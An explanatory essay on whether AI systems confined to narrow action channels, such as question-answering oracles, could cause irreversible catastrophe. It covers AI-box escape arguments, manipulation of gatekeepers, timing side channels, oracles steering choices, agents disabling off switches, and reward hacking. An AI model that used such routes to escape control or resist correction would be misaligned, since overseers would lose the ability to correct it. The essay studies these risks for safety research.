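# Can an AI system with limited means of acting cause irreversible catastrophe?

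## What is a limited action channel, and what is the dispute about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, writing software or planning a project. An AI system can affect the world outside its computer only through the routes its output takes, such as to a screen that somebody reads, to another program or to a motor. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have long disagreed about whether keeping those routes few and narrow would prevent an irreversible disaster. Some think that a sufficiently capable system could still cause one, even if it could only answer questions or talk to a handful of people. Others think that the restriction, together with human checking, physical obstacles and society's capacity to recover, would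 stop the harm or let people undo it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the bluntest statement of the pessimistic view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He claims that a system with high enough cognitive powers needs only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to gain, without much difficulty, overpowering abilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. In this debate, a capable AI system is one at or above the level of human experts at planning, persuasion, research or computer work. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Yudkowsky's claim concerns systems towards that end of the range. How plausible it is depends a great deal on the system, because an argument that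 holds for a superintelligence may fail for a system that is only as good as a human expert.

### Four ways a channel can be narrow

An action channel is any route by which an AI system's output affects the world. Text on a screen is an action channel if a person reads it and then does something differently. Commands to a computer, signals to a machine, and routes that the designers left open by accident are also action channels. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, discusses oracles, which are AI systems permitted only to answer questions. It notes that an oracle is still causally connected to the world through the questions it receives and the answers it gives, and it assumes that an intelligent enough oracle could have a deep impact that way. Whether it could depends partly on how narrow the channel is, and a channel can be narrow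 in four ways.

Bandwidth is how much information the channel carries, measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, so ten bits can pick out one message from 1,024, and a system restricted to *N* possible answers sends at most log₂ *N* bits per answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an oracle restricted in this way, which can only choose from a limited set of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. The total over time also matters, since a thousand yes/no answers carry up to a thousand bits.

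A channel may also be narrow because it reaches few people or machines. A system that talks to one trained reader has a narrower channel in this sense than one with a million users, even if every conversation is equally long.

Requiring a check before an AI system's output takes effect narrows its action channel, even if the output is no shorter. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars by itself. The two might produce the same words, but a person has to place the trades the first one recommends and can decline to. That person is a gatekeeper, someone who decides whether an output takes effect or whether to lift the system's restrictions.

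Leverage is how much the world changes in response to a given output, whatever its length. One bit can switch on a desk lamp or open the gates of a dam. Leverage is the hardest of the four to judge from the channel itself, because it depends on what people have connected to the channel and how much weight they give to the answer. Measures based on information tend to miss it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention one candidate measure, "empowerment", which is the capacity of a system's actions to influence what the system will later sense. Empowerment is close to zero for a system that can only watch, as it should be. But it counts the distinguishable differences a system can make regardless of their size, so it rates the lamp and the dam equally.

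The table below lists five arrangements, roughly from narrowest to widest. One involves an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction.

| Channel | Bandwidth | Reach | Checks before an effect | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | One bit per question | Whoever asked | The asker decides what to do | Depends almost wholly on the question |
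| Text read by one person | Thousands of bits per page | One reader | The reader's judgement | Whatever that reader is able and willing to do |
| A public chatbot | Similar, in every conversation | Up to many millions of people | Each user's judgement, plus any filters | Usually small per reply, possibly large in total |
| An agent with internet access | High, in both directions | Any connected person or machine | Often none before a given step | Whatever its accounts, money and software allow |
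| Control of robots | A continuous stream of signals | The machines it controls | Often none, since motion follows the signal | Direct physical change |

The order is only rough because the four kinds of narrowness vary independently. A yes/no answer to a head of government in a crisis could matter more than a year of chatbot conversations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale illustrates this. They sort environments into simulated, mediated (where the system can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries) and physical, combine these with the amount of control the system has, and grade the result from E.0 to E.5. A system with comprehensive influence that acts only through people scores E.4, which is higher than the E.3 for a system with constrained influence in a physical environment. They offer these grades as rules of thumb, but the ranking is reasonable because a system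 that many people obey can do more than a robot arm bolted to a bench.

A system may also leave the row where it started. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a confined AI system to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. A system that can talk to users could ask, pay or trick some of them into helping, and a system that can use the internet could do what a remote worker or a hacker does. "Limited" can therefore mean limited at the start or limited throughout, and Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* is about a system limited at the start.

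### The argument in three premises

The pessimistic argument has three premises, and each has a matching objection.

1. Any useful channel lets the system change the world. The objection is that some channels are useful even though every output they permit is harmless.
2. A capable system with harmful aims or badly specified goals could turn that change into a catastrophe. The objection is that skill at thinking does not supply the materials, money, authority and cooperation that a catastrophe would take.
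3. The catastrophe could pass the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent the outcome, before anyone corrects it. The objection is that harm on such a scale takes time and leaves traces, so people could notice it, stop it and recover.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of the supplement. They grant that developers could easily stop an AI system from affecting anything by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near, but then nobody could get a cancer cure out of it either. In their example, developers instead let the system talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of obtaining technology that no human could invent. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the system can then act through her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often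 mistake this for a claim about manipulation. They think a smart enough system could probably persuade a suspicious gatekeeper, but the Alice case doesn't depend on that, because she can be entirely loyal to her employers and still build the wrong thing.

The weak point of the first premise is the word "useful". The Alice case is convincing for tasks whose results people cannot check, but much less so for tasks with an easy and reliable check. Yudkowsky nearly concedes this in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue about the narrowest channel anyone has seriously proposed. The system writes proofs of theorems that people have picked in advance, using the standard axioms of mathematics. A separate program checks each proof and reports only 0 or 1. Bob, the sceptic, agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice answers that it could carry mathematics further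 than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob counts a system as useful only if it can save the world from other, more dangerous AI systems, and he may be right that this one could not. But it would be useful by any ordinary standard, so Alice has found a counterexample to the first premise.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing for a milder version of the pessimistic view, that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety from a superintelligence. This is far easier to defend than *AGI Ruin*, which expects the system to break out without much difficulty.

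The second premise mentions goals. A misaligned goal is one that differs from what the designers intended, and it need not involve hatred or consciousness. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways such goals can arise in reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a system according to a reward signal. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The second is that a system trained with a suitable reward learns behavior that doesn't fit new situations. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so where there were no monsters.

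Whether advanced systems would pursue dangerous goals is a separate debate, which Bales and colleagues review. Some argue that many different goals would give a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Others reply that what matters is the particular goals developers end up producing, or doubt that advanced systems need goals at all. Bales and colleagues find little consensus, with estimates ranging from near-certain extinction to a risk too small to deserve priority. The dispute about channels concerns how much harm a system could do, assuming for the sake of argument that it has harmful or badly specified goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between what systems can do to undermine human control and how often, and why, they do it.

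The third premise requires the damage to be irreversible as well as severe. *AGI Ruin* places almost all of the danger in what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first occasion on which a failure would be irreversible and nobody could learn from it and try again. Official definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), counts a situation as loss of control if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only "impossible" describes an irreversible outcome. A disaster that ends in recovery, even an extremely costly one, counts against the third premise.

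### Capability, autonomy and access

The second premise is where the limits on a channel should matter most, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way of setting it out. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do), its autonomy (how far it can select and carry out actions without human intervention) and its access (the channels of influence open to it). Their formula for a system acting on its own is

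capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action.

The plus signs stand for a combination, not an arithmetic sum, and the arrow leads only to a potential, which does not imply that harm will follow. Sienicki and Sienicki warn, and sceptics of the pessimistic argument would agree, that cognitive capability "does not automatically confer physical, economic, institutional, or political power". For example, a system may be brilliant at mathematics and have almost no influence beyond the people who use it.

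A system with a limited action channel has high capability but little access. The dispute is over how far capability can make up for missing access. Pessimists think it can do so to a large extent, because a clever enough system could use the little access it has to get more. Sceptics think it can do little, because a plan has no effect unless something carries it out. Sienicki and Sienicki give some support to each view. Removing a permission does remove an option, since a system that can only read a database cannot alter it. But the system's output may go to people or programs that can alter it, so an assessment has to follow the output through to its effects. They add that access can grow over time, as operators widen a system's role or the system obtains further help, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence about later ones.

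They also rightly decline to multiply the factors together, because a zero for any one of them would then imply no danger. A system with hardly any autonomy can still help a person who intends harm, and a single action can have lasting effects without any long-term planning. The scheme has no units and yields no probability. It is useful mainly for making people who propose a scenario specify where the influence comes from. Sienicki and Sienicki want every later stage specified just as explicitly, since evidence that a failure could start or spread does not show that humanity would never recover from it.

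### Why argue about narrow channels when the real ones are wide?

AI companies generally do not isolate their systems. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 sceptics assured them nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI system much freedom of action. They now call that exchange quaint, because companies connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email. An argument about a system that is only allowed to talk to Alice can therefore seem outdated.

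The question still matters for systems with wide channels. A system can send anything through a wide channel that it could send through a narrow one, unless the wide channel has stricter checks. So if a narrow channel is enough to cause irreversible catastrophe, a wider one is too, and restricting a dangerous system would do little to reduce the risk. If a narrow channel is not enough, restriction is a real safeguard, and people can apply it without first understanding how the system works internally.

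Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of safeguard in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They argue that too little is known about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so policymakers should instead focus on where people deploy a system, what opportunities it has to affect the world, and which of those it has permission to use. They advise asking whether the task needs each opportunity and cutting permissions to the minimum. But they also note that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more opportunities and permissions. If that worked reliably, a system would not stay limited to the minimum. The safeguard's value therefore depends on the answer to the narrow question, at least as far as persuasion goes.

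A proof that an AI system could cause irreversible catastrophe through narrow channels would show that it could do so through wide ones too. Proving the opposite would leave open whether wide channels are dangerous and whether anyone will restrict AI systems to narrow ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that no one will, because a company that restricted its system would lose ground to a more reckless competitor. That prediction about companies and governments could be correct even if every premise about narrow channels were false.

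The Singapore document, published in August 2026, judged that existing systems were still not capable enough for a loss of control, but noted growing evidence of the relevant abilities. Many of those systems already had internet access and tools, so the judgement applies even more strongly to the same systems when they are limited to a narrow channel. The current dispute is about more capable systems.

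## When is a harm irreversible?

The third premise of the pessimistic argument requires a harm that nobody can reverse, but people use "irreversible" to mean several different things. Suppose a fault scrambles a town's land register, the record of who owns which plot. If no other record of its contents exists, nobody can undo the harm. The town can compensate a family that loses its house in the confusion, but the money doesn't bring the house back. If old deeds survive in attics and solicitors' offices, surveyors and courts might re-establish every title after ten years of work. The harm is then repairable, even if the repair costs more than the houses are worth.

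Deleting the register's backup while the register itself is intact takes nothing from any owner that day, but it makes the next ordinary fault permanent. With the backup, a clerk could have fixed that fault in an afternoon.

In the debate about AI, a harm is irreversible if nothing people can do afterwards would restore a state as good as before in the respects that matter. A repair that is possible in principle does not count if nobody has the knowledge, materials, money, authority or time to carry it out.

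### States and ways back

Researchers in reinforcement learning make this idea precise by modeling the world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state is lost when no sequence of actions leads back to it. Five states are enough to model the land register.

| State | Register | Backup | Possible next steps |
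|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Correct | Yes | A fault leads to Damaged; deleting the backup leads to Exposed |
| Damaged | Scrambled | Yes | Restoring leads to Intact; deleting the backup leads to Lost |
| Exposed | Correct | No | Copying leads to Intact; a fault leads to Lost |
| Lost | Scrambled | No | Collecting fresh claims from owners leads to Replaced |
| Replaced | New, from fresh claims | Yes | Wiping everything leads to Lost |

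From Intact, Damaged or Exposed, the town can still reach all five states. From Lost, it can reach only Lost and Replaced, so it can never return to the three states that contain the old information. A fault that moves the town from Intact to Damaged can be reversed, but the same fault is irreversible when the town is Exposed, because it then moves the town to Lost.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn this into a number. They define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

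*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, the maximum is over all policies, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and no higher than 1. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing, and *R* is the best achievable probability of ever reaching *y*. That gives 1 for the way from Damaged to Intact and 0 for the way from Lost to Intact. With a lower γ, slow repairs score less than quick ones. At γ = 0.9 a repair in one step scores 0.9 and a repair in ten steps about 0.35, while an impossible repair still scores 0. Time is the only cost in the formula, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, so a quick repair that bankrupts the town scores as well as a quick and cheap one.

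Real repairs can also fail. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise the usual methods for letting a machine explore unfamiliar surroundings, because those methods assume that every state is reachable from every other. In such a world "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical systems are not like that, and a robot helicopter cannot recover by itself from a crash. But insisting on a guaranteed way back would rule out almost everything, since there is nearly always some chance of a fatal run of bad luck. Moldovan and Abbeel instead call a policy δ-safe if somebody could recall the machine at a time *T* and get it home with probability at least δ:

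E[probability of returning home from *S*ₜ] ≥ δ.

Here *S*ₜ is the state at the moment of recall, and the average also covers uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose the town deletes an old backup to make a new one, and one copying attempt in ten scrambles the register. If the recall comes while there is no backup, the chance of getting back to Intact is 0.9, so the plan passes at δ = 0.9 and fails at δ = 0.95.

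Two of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples matter well beyond robots. In the first, one of two routes leads home, but nobody knows which. They count this as unsafe and require a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities. The second shows that the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one. For example, deleting an old backup is fairly safe if the next step is to make a new copy, but reckless if it is a risky upgrade. A gatekeeper who sees only the request to delete cannot tell which plan it belongs to.

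A check for a way back is also only as reliable as the model it uses. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes tests with a simulated Mars rover. One version ignored the return journey and soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a return path but used a model in which every place was reachable, so the check ruled nothing out.

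### Which losses count?

One objection is that nearly every act is irreversible in some respect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, even for someone who wanted one, because a broken egg can't be made whole. Checking only whether the starting state is still reachable also fails to distinguish small losses from large ones, because that state is unreachable whether one vase is broken or a hundred.

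Their remedy is relative reachability. It compares the present state *x* with a baseline *b*, such as the state that would have come about if the system had done nothing, and averages the loss of reachability over all *n* states *s*:

*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0).

With Intact as the baseline and γ = 1, Damaged and Exposed score 0, while Lost scores 3/5 because three of the five states are out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent must push a box out of its way. Every push changes something, but a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Agents with a penalty based on simple unreachability pushed the box into the corner, while those with a penalty based on relative reachability took a slightly longer path and left the box where they could still move it.

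The choice of baseline also mattered. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative-reachability penalty took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change, and the measure did not distinguish it from damage done by the agent.

Relative reachability is an improvement, but its scores still depend on how somebody describes the states. Replaced scores 3/5, the same as Lost, although the town can sell houses again only if it has a new register. Or suppose the world is described by independent yes/no facts that all start at "yes" and can turn to "no" but never back. Losing any one fact puts half of all the states out of reach, so a broken vase and an extinct species both score 0.5. A hundred broken vases score almost 1, only about twice the score for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving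 each state a weight, which a system could learn from human feedback. The weights are the right place for the value judgement, but somebody still has to make it.

Whether breaking a vase does irreversible harm depends on why the vase matters. If the owner only needs something to hold flowers, they can buy another, and the harm is reversible. If the owner's grandmother made it, the harm is irreversible but small, and the owner may accept compensation. The extinction of a species is a much larger irreversible harm, because every later generation loses the species too. But whether the loss of a species can be reversed depends on what people stored beforehand. If they froze a plant's seeds, they can restore the plant after it disappears from the wild, though doing so is expensive.

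Leaked data is the oddest of these examples because the owner still has all the files. The harm is that someone else now has them too, which a description of the world that lists only files and disks would leave out. Changing a leaked password repairs most of the harm, but a leaked medical history has no such remedy because nobody can check that every copy is gone.

It also matters whose options a measure counts. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability disabled it. This follows from the formula, because *R* counts what the agent can reach, and an agent that stays on can reach more. But disabling the switch removes a means of correction for the people who might want to use it. In the dispute about AI, the relevant options for reversing a harm are those open to people.

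### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is the usual starting point for deciding which losses count as irreversible for humanity as a whole. It calls a disaster endurable if people can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A brutal empire that ruled for ten years would be terminal for many of its victims but endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky in his argument about the first critical try, rules out trial and error for existential disasters, though smaller failures may teach people something first.

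The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice* (2020), Ord sorts these catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Sienicki and Sienicki keep extinction and collapse but replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of regaining it.

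A healthy, prosperous population that could never again overrule its AI systems would be permanently disempowered, but whether it lived in a dystopia would depend on how good people's lives were. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines four broad approaches to defining the term and warns that the arguments for preferring one definition over another are often far from conclusive. Disempowerment is a more useful third endpoint here than dystopia, because the dispute about AI systems with limited means of acting is largely about control.

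Each endpoint prevents recovery in a different way. After extinction nobody is left to act, so people can only prevent it. After a collapse, recovery depends on whether survivors still have the knowledge, resources and organisation to rebuild, though they need not reproduce today's institutions. After disempowerment, people may have all of those things but lack the authority to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that keeping one good does not make up for the permanent loss of another, so avoiding an existential outcome means avoiding all three endpoints.

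They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. Let *p* be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens. The probability of an existential outcome by this route is

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

If *p* were 10% and *Q* were 95%, the result would be 0.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. The total must also include existential outcomes that occur without any such catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of control.

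A safety measure can lower *Q* and still reduce existential risk. If 11 possible futures in 100 contain a catastrophe, and ten of those 11 end in recovery, *Q* is about 91%. A measure that prevents eight of the recoverable catastrophes and halves the chance of the permanent one lowers *Q* to 80%. Anyone who judged it by *Q* alone would reject it, even though it halves existential risk from 1% to 0.5%.

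Sienicki and Sienicki hold that to call a loss irreversible, one has to explain what blocks each realistic route to recovery. A society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery expresses uncertainty without showing that recovery is impossible. This is a demanding standard, but a fair one for pessimists to meet, because many of their scenarios describe the disaster in far more detail than the centuries after it. Requiring a loss to be permanent can be too strict, however. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that this would exclude a civilization that lay crippled for millions of years and then recovered. Nothing that people could do in the meantime would have restored it.

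### How a battery update ended the Viking 1 mission

The American space probe Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending weather data and pictures six years later. By January 1982, however, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. According to *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983), the controllers decided, on the advice of battery experts, to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. In November 1982 they sent the lander new instructions to do this, and no signal came back.

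Within days, the controllers discovered that the new battery instructions had overwritten the data used to point the lander's main antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so any command to correct the pointing would have to arrive through the misdirected antenna.

To get round this, the controllers calculated where the antenna would point if the lander's computer treated the battery numbers as directions. They transmitted at high power, in the hope that enough of the signal would enter the antenna from the side, and had new software written so that they could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. Ten months before the accident, they had also programmed the lander to transmit by itself if no command arrived for about eight weeks. But it transmitted through the same antenna, and the controllers heard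 nothing when they listened in February 1983. They stopped trying to recover the mission in March. Mudgway mentions other faults that may have helped to keep the lander silent, such as a computer that had switched off or an antenna that had stuck.

The battery update that did this was tiny. Controllers sent commands to the lander at four bits per second, usually in a 15-minute window, which is enough time for 3,600 bits, or about 450 typed characters. The update's effects were irreversible because it damaged the mechanism that controllers used to correct mistakes. A mistake of the same length in the camera settings would have spoiled some pictures until the next set of commands corrected it. In the terms of the previous section, the update had very low bandwidth and very high leverage.

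Viking 1 is a limited analogy for a society, because nobody could reach the lander to repair it, whereas on Earth somebody usually can. A society also has many institutions that repair things, and they do not all depend on a single component, as the lander's communications did on its antenna. To cause similarly irreversible harm to a society, an AI system would have to disable many means of repair, or something they all depend on. The second possibility is more worrying. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or sources of information. The lander's automatic fallback failed in this way because it guarded against the loss of a receiver but relied on the same antenna as everything else.

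### The race between drift and correction

A working repair mechanism can still be too slow. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase later falls off the end and breaks. The vase is still whole when the agent lets go, so a measure of only the present state would detect no harm. They therefore compare how events would unfold from each state if the agent did nothing further. If nobody can reach the belt in time, the harm is already irreversible while the vase is intact. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* similarly points out that an existential catastrophe for humanity may unfold slowly, without a sudden, visible disaster at its start.

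A little arithmetic shows how such a point can arise. Suppose that damage grows by a fraction *g* of its present size each day, and that people can repair at most *c* units a day. The daily change in the damage *x* is then roughly

*gx* − *c*,

which is negative only while *x* is below *c*/*g*. If damage grows by 10% a day and people can repair 5 units a day, the threshold is 50 units. At 40 units they repair more than the day's growth and the damage shrinks. At 60 units they repair just as much as before and the damage grows anyway. Unless they can find more repair capacity or slow the growth, they have already lost, even if 60 units is a small amount compared with the final damage.

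Delay matters because the damage grows while nobody is repairing it. If it starts at 10 units, it passes the threshold of 50 on the seventeenth day. Before then, people have to complete the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki list: detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. If the damage grew half as fast, at 5% a day, the threshold would rise to 100 units and people would have until the forty-eighth day, almost three times as long. People can also respond sooner by setting an automatic limit, which can cut off a process before anyone understands what is wrong with it.

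The model is crude, because real damage stops growing when there is nothing left to damage and, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a disruption can provoke responses that dampen it. They also caution against reading too much into a version of the race that often comes up in discussions of AI, in which new capabilities reach users faster than people can assess them and prepare a response. That mismatch does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can delay a release.

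Damage is much harder to reverse when it also reduces the capacity for repair. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a communications failure that hinders the emergency services, which delays the repairs to the communications. In the example above, suppose the damage stands at 40 units and is shrinking, and then something cuts repair capacity from 5 units a day to 3. The threshold drops from 50 units to 30, and the damage now grows faster than people can repair it. On Viking 1, repair capacity fell almost to nothing in a single step, and after that even a fault that never grew was permanent.

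## How little output is enough to do great damage?

The update that silenced Viking 1 was at most a few thousand bits long, and far shorter messages can identify one possibility among a great many. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of *n* bits, so twenty yes/no answers can identify any one of 1,048,576 items, enough to find any word in a very large dictionary.

A count of the system's output has to include every difference the receiver can detect. A system limited to "yes" and "no" that can also stay silent has three outputs, or about 1.6 bits. If it can reply at any second within a 17-minute period and somebody notes the time, the timing adds about ten more bits. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the proof-writing oracle, Bob raises this problem as soon as Alice proposes an answer of a few bits. Alice suggests controlling the timing, and delivering every reply after the same delay would remove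 the extra bits.

### Short answers and long searches

The length of a message is a poor measure of the work needed to produce it. A random password of eight characters, drawn from 32 symbols, contains 40 bits. Its owner can type it in seconds, but someone guessing a thousand passwords a second could need almost 35 years to find it.

The prime factors of large numbers are another example. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of a 270-digit number, which Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found with its AI system Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 chip-years, equivalent to some 1,100 chips running day and night. One factor fits into 448 bits, the length of 56 typed characters, and dividing the number by it gives the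 other. Each factor of the 2,048-bit number RSA-2048 would be a little over twice as long, about 1,024 bits, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that non-quantum computers still cannot find them.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to put a number on such results. If a random choice would do at least as well with probability *p*, the result represents

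log₂(1/*p*) bits

of optimization power. Finding the best of 1,024 equally likely plans therefore counts as ten bits. The measure describes how improbable the result is, and the effort can be much smaller than trying every candidate. If a system can use *n* bits to point into a long list of random plans, it can choose the best of 2ⁿ for its own purposes. With 20 bits, a hostile system could choose the most harmful plan in a million.

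A long answer can still leave the system little choice. Only one pair of primes multiplies to give Weis's number. If people require the smaller prime first and discard any pair with the wrong product, the system can only choose whether to answer. A building plan of the same length would be much riskier, because many different plans would look good enough to build and the system could choose among them.

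### What a short list guarantees, and what it costs

People can examine every possible answer in advance if there are few enough of them. Let *L* be the list of permitted answers, and let *u*(*l*) measure how well things turn out if the system gives answer *l* and people act on it. Whatever the system chooses, the result is at least as good as

min *u*(*l*), taken over all *l* in *L*.

For example, a hospital could let an oracle choose among eight treatments that its doctors already consider suitable for a patient. The worst the oracle could do is pick the least suitable one. This holds even for a superintelligence with terrible goals, if the doctors judged all eight correctly and the oracle has no other way to affect anything.

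Each additional bit doubles the number of answers reviewers must judge. In the table below, they take one minute per answer, and each answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and missed. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(2ⁿ).

| Bits | Possible answers | Time to judge them all | Chance that the list contains a missed danger |
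|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 minutes | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 65% |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 2.1 million years | Practically certain |

A system that picked answers at random would rarely pick a mistake, even from the 20-bit list. A hostile system that could recognize a mistake would choose it whenever the list contained one, so people would face the full 65% risk. When the answers have a simple structure, reviewers don't need to check each one. Extra decimal places in a temperature forecast, for example, make little difference to what people do. But 40 bits is only five typed characters, and without such a structure, that already allows too many answers to check one by one.

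### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017, also circulated as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*), Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that can only give answers from a list of allowed outputs. They assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one conceivable output that would lead people to release it. Designers must keep every such output off the list. In the most extreme version, they ask one question and accept only yes or no.

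For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that. This requires one judgement instead of an enormous number, but that judgement is hard to make because a message's effect depends on what its readers already have. If they already have plan B, the message "use plan B" is as dangerous as the plan itself. The criterion also considers only whether a message could free the oracle, so a message that meets it could still do other harm, such as ruining a pension fund.

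The reward defines the rest of the question. Suppose the list contains |*L*| companies and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If its choice finishes in place *r*, the reward is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. In Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), an invitation to suggest good questions for oracles, the example is a choice among a million research projects. People fund the team the oracle names and another team picked at random, and after a year they reward the oracle if its team did better. The answer contains about 20 bits and could be very valuable.

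One commenter on *Contest* pointed out that an oracle limited to a fixed list of options can still steer the outcome to some extent. If one of the options would stop a hostile AI system from arising, an oracle that stood to gain from that system would recommend a different one. The guarantee still holds, because the result is no worse than the worst option. But reviewers have to consider what would happen if the oracle withheld the best option when it was most needed.

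The design also requires the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this could happen with two oracles. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask each oracle for half of the answer. They have approved all 32 possible 5-bit messages, but two such messages can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and nobody has judged the combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. This works only for questions with parts that people can check separately.

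A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's short summary of the work, asked whether this amounts to assuming that the AI system will "play nice". They were discussing the paper's other design, which rewards an oracle only for answers nobody reads, but both designs rely on the same assumption. Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can build it to care about a single episode. That reply is weak for systems that acquire their goals through training, as illustrated by the system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Someone who asks a thousand questions needs the assumption unless they can check each answer before going on, though it is unnecessary for a single question if the person asking has judged every possible answer.

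### One bit in a missile-warning system

A single bit can skip a song or report a nuclear attack. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the control centre of Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put Oko into service in 1982, although it was not fully ready. A satellite reported a launch from a base in Montana, followed by four more. The alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He decided it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected off cloud tops had triggered the alerts.

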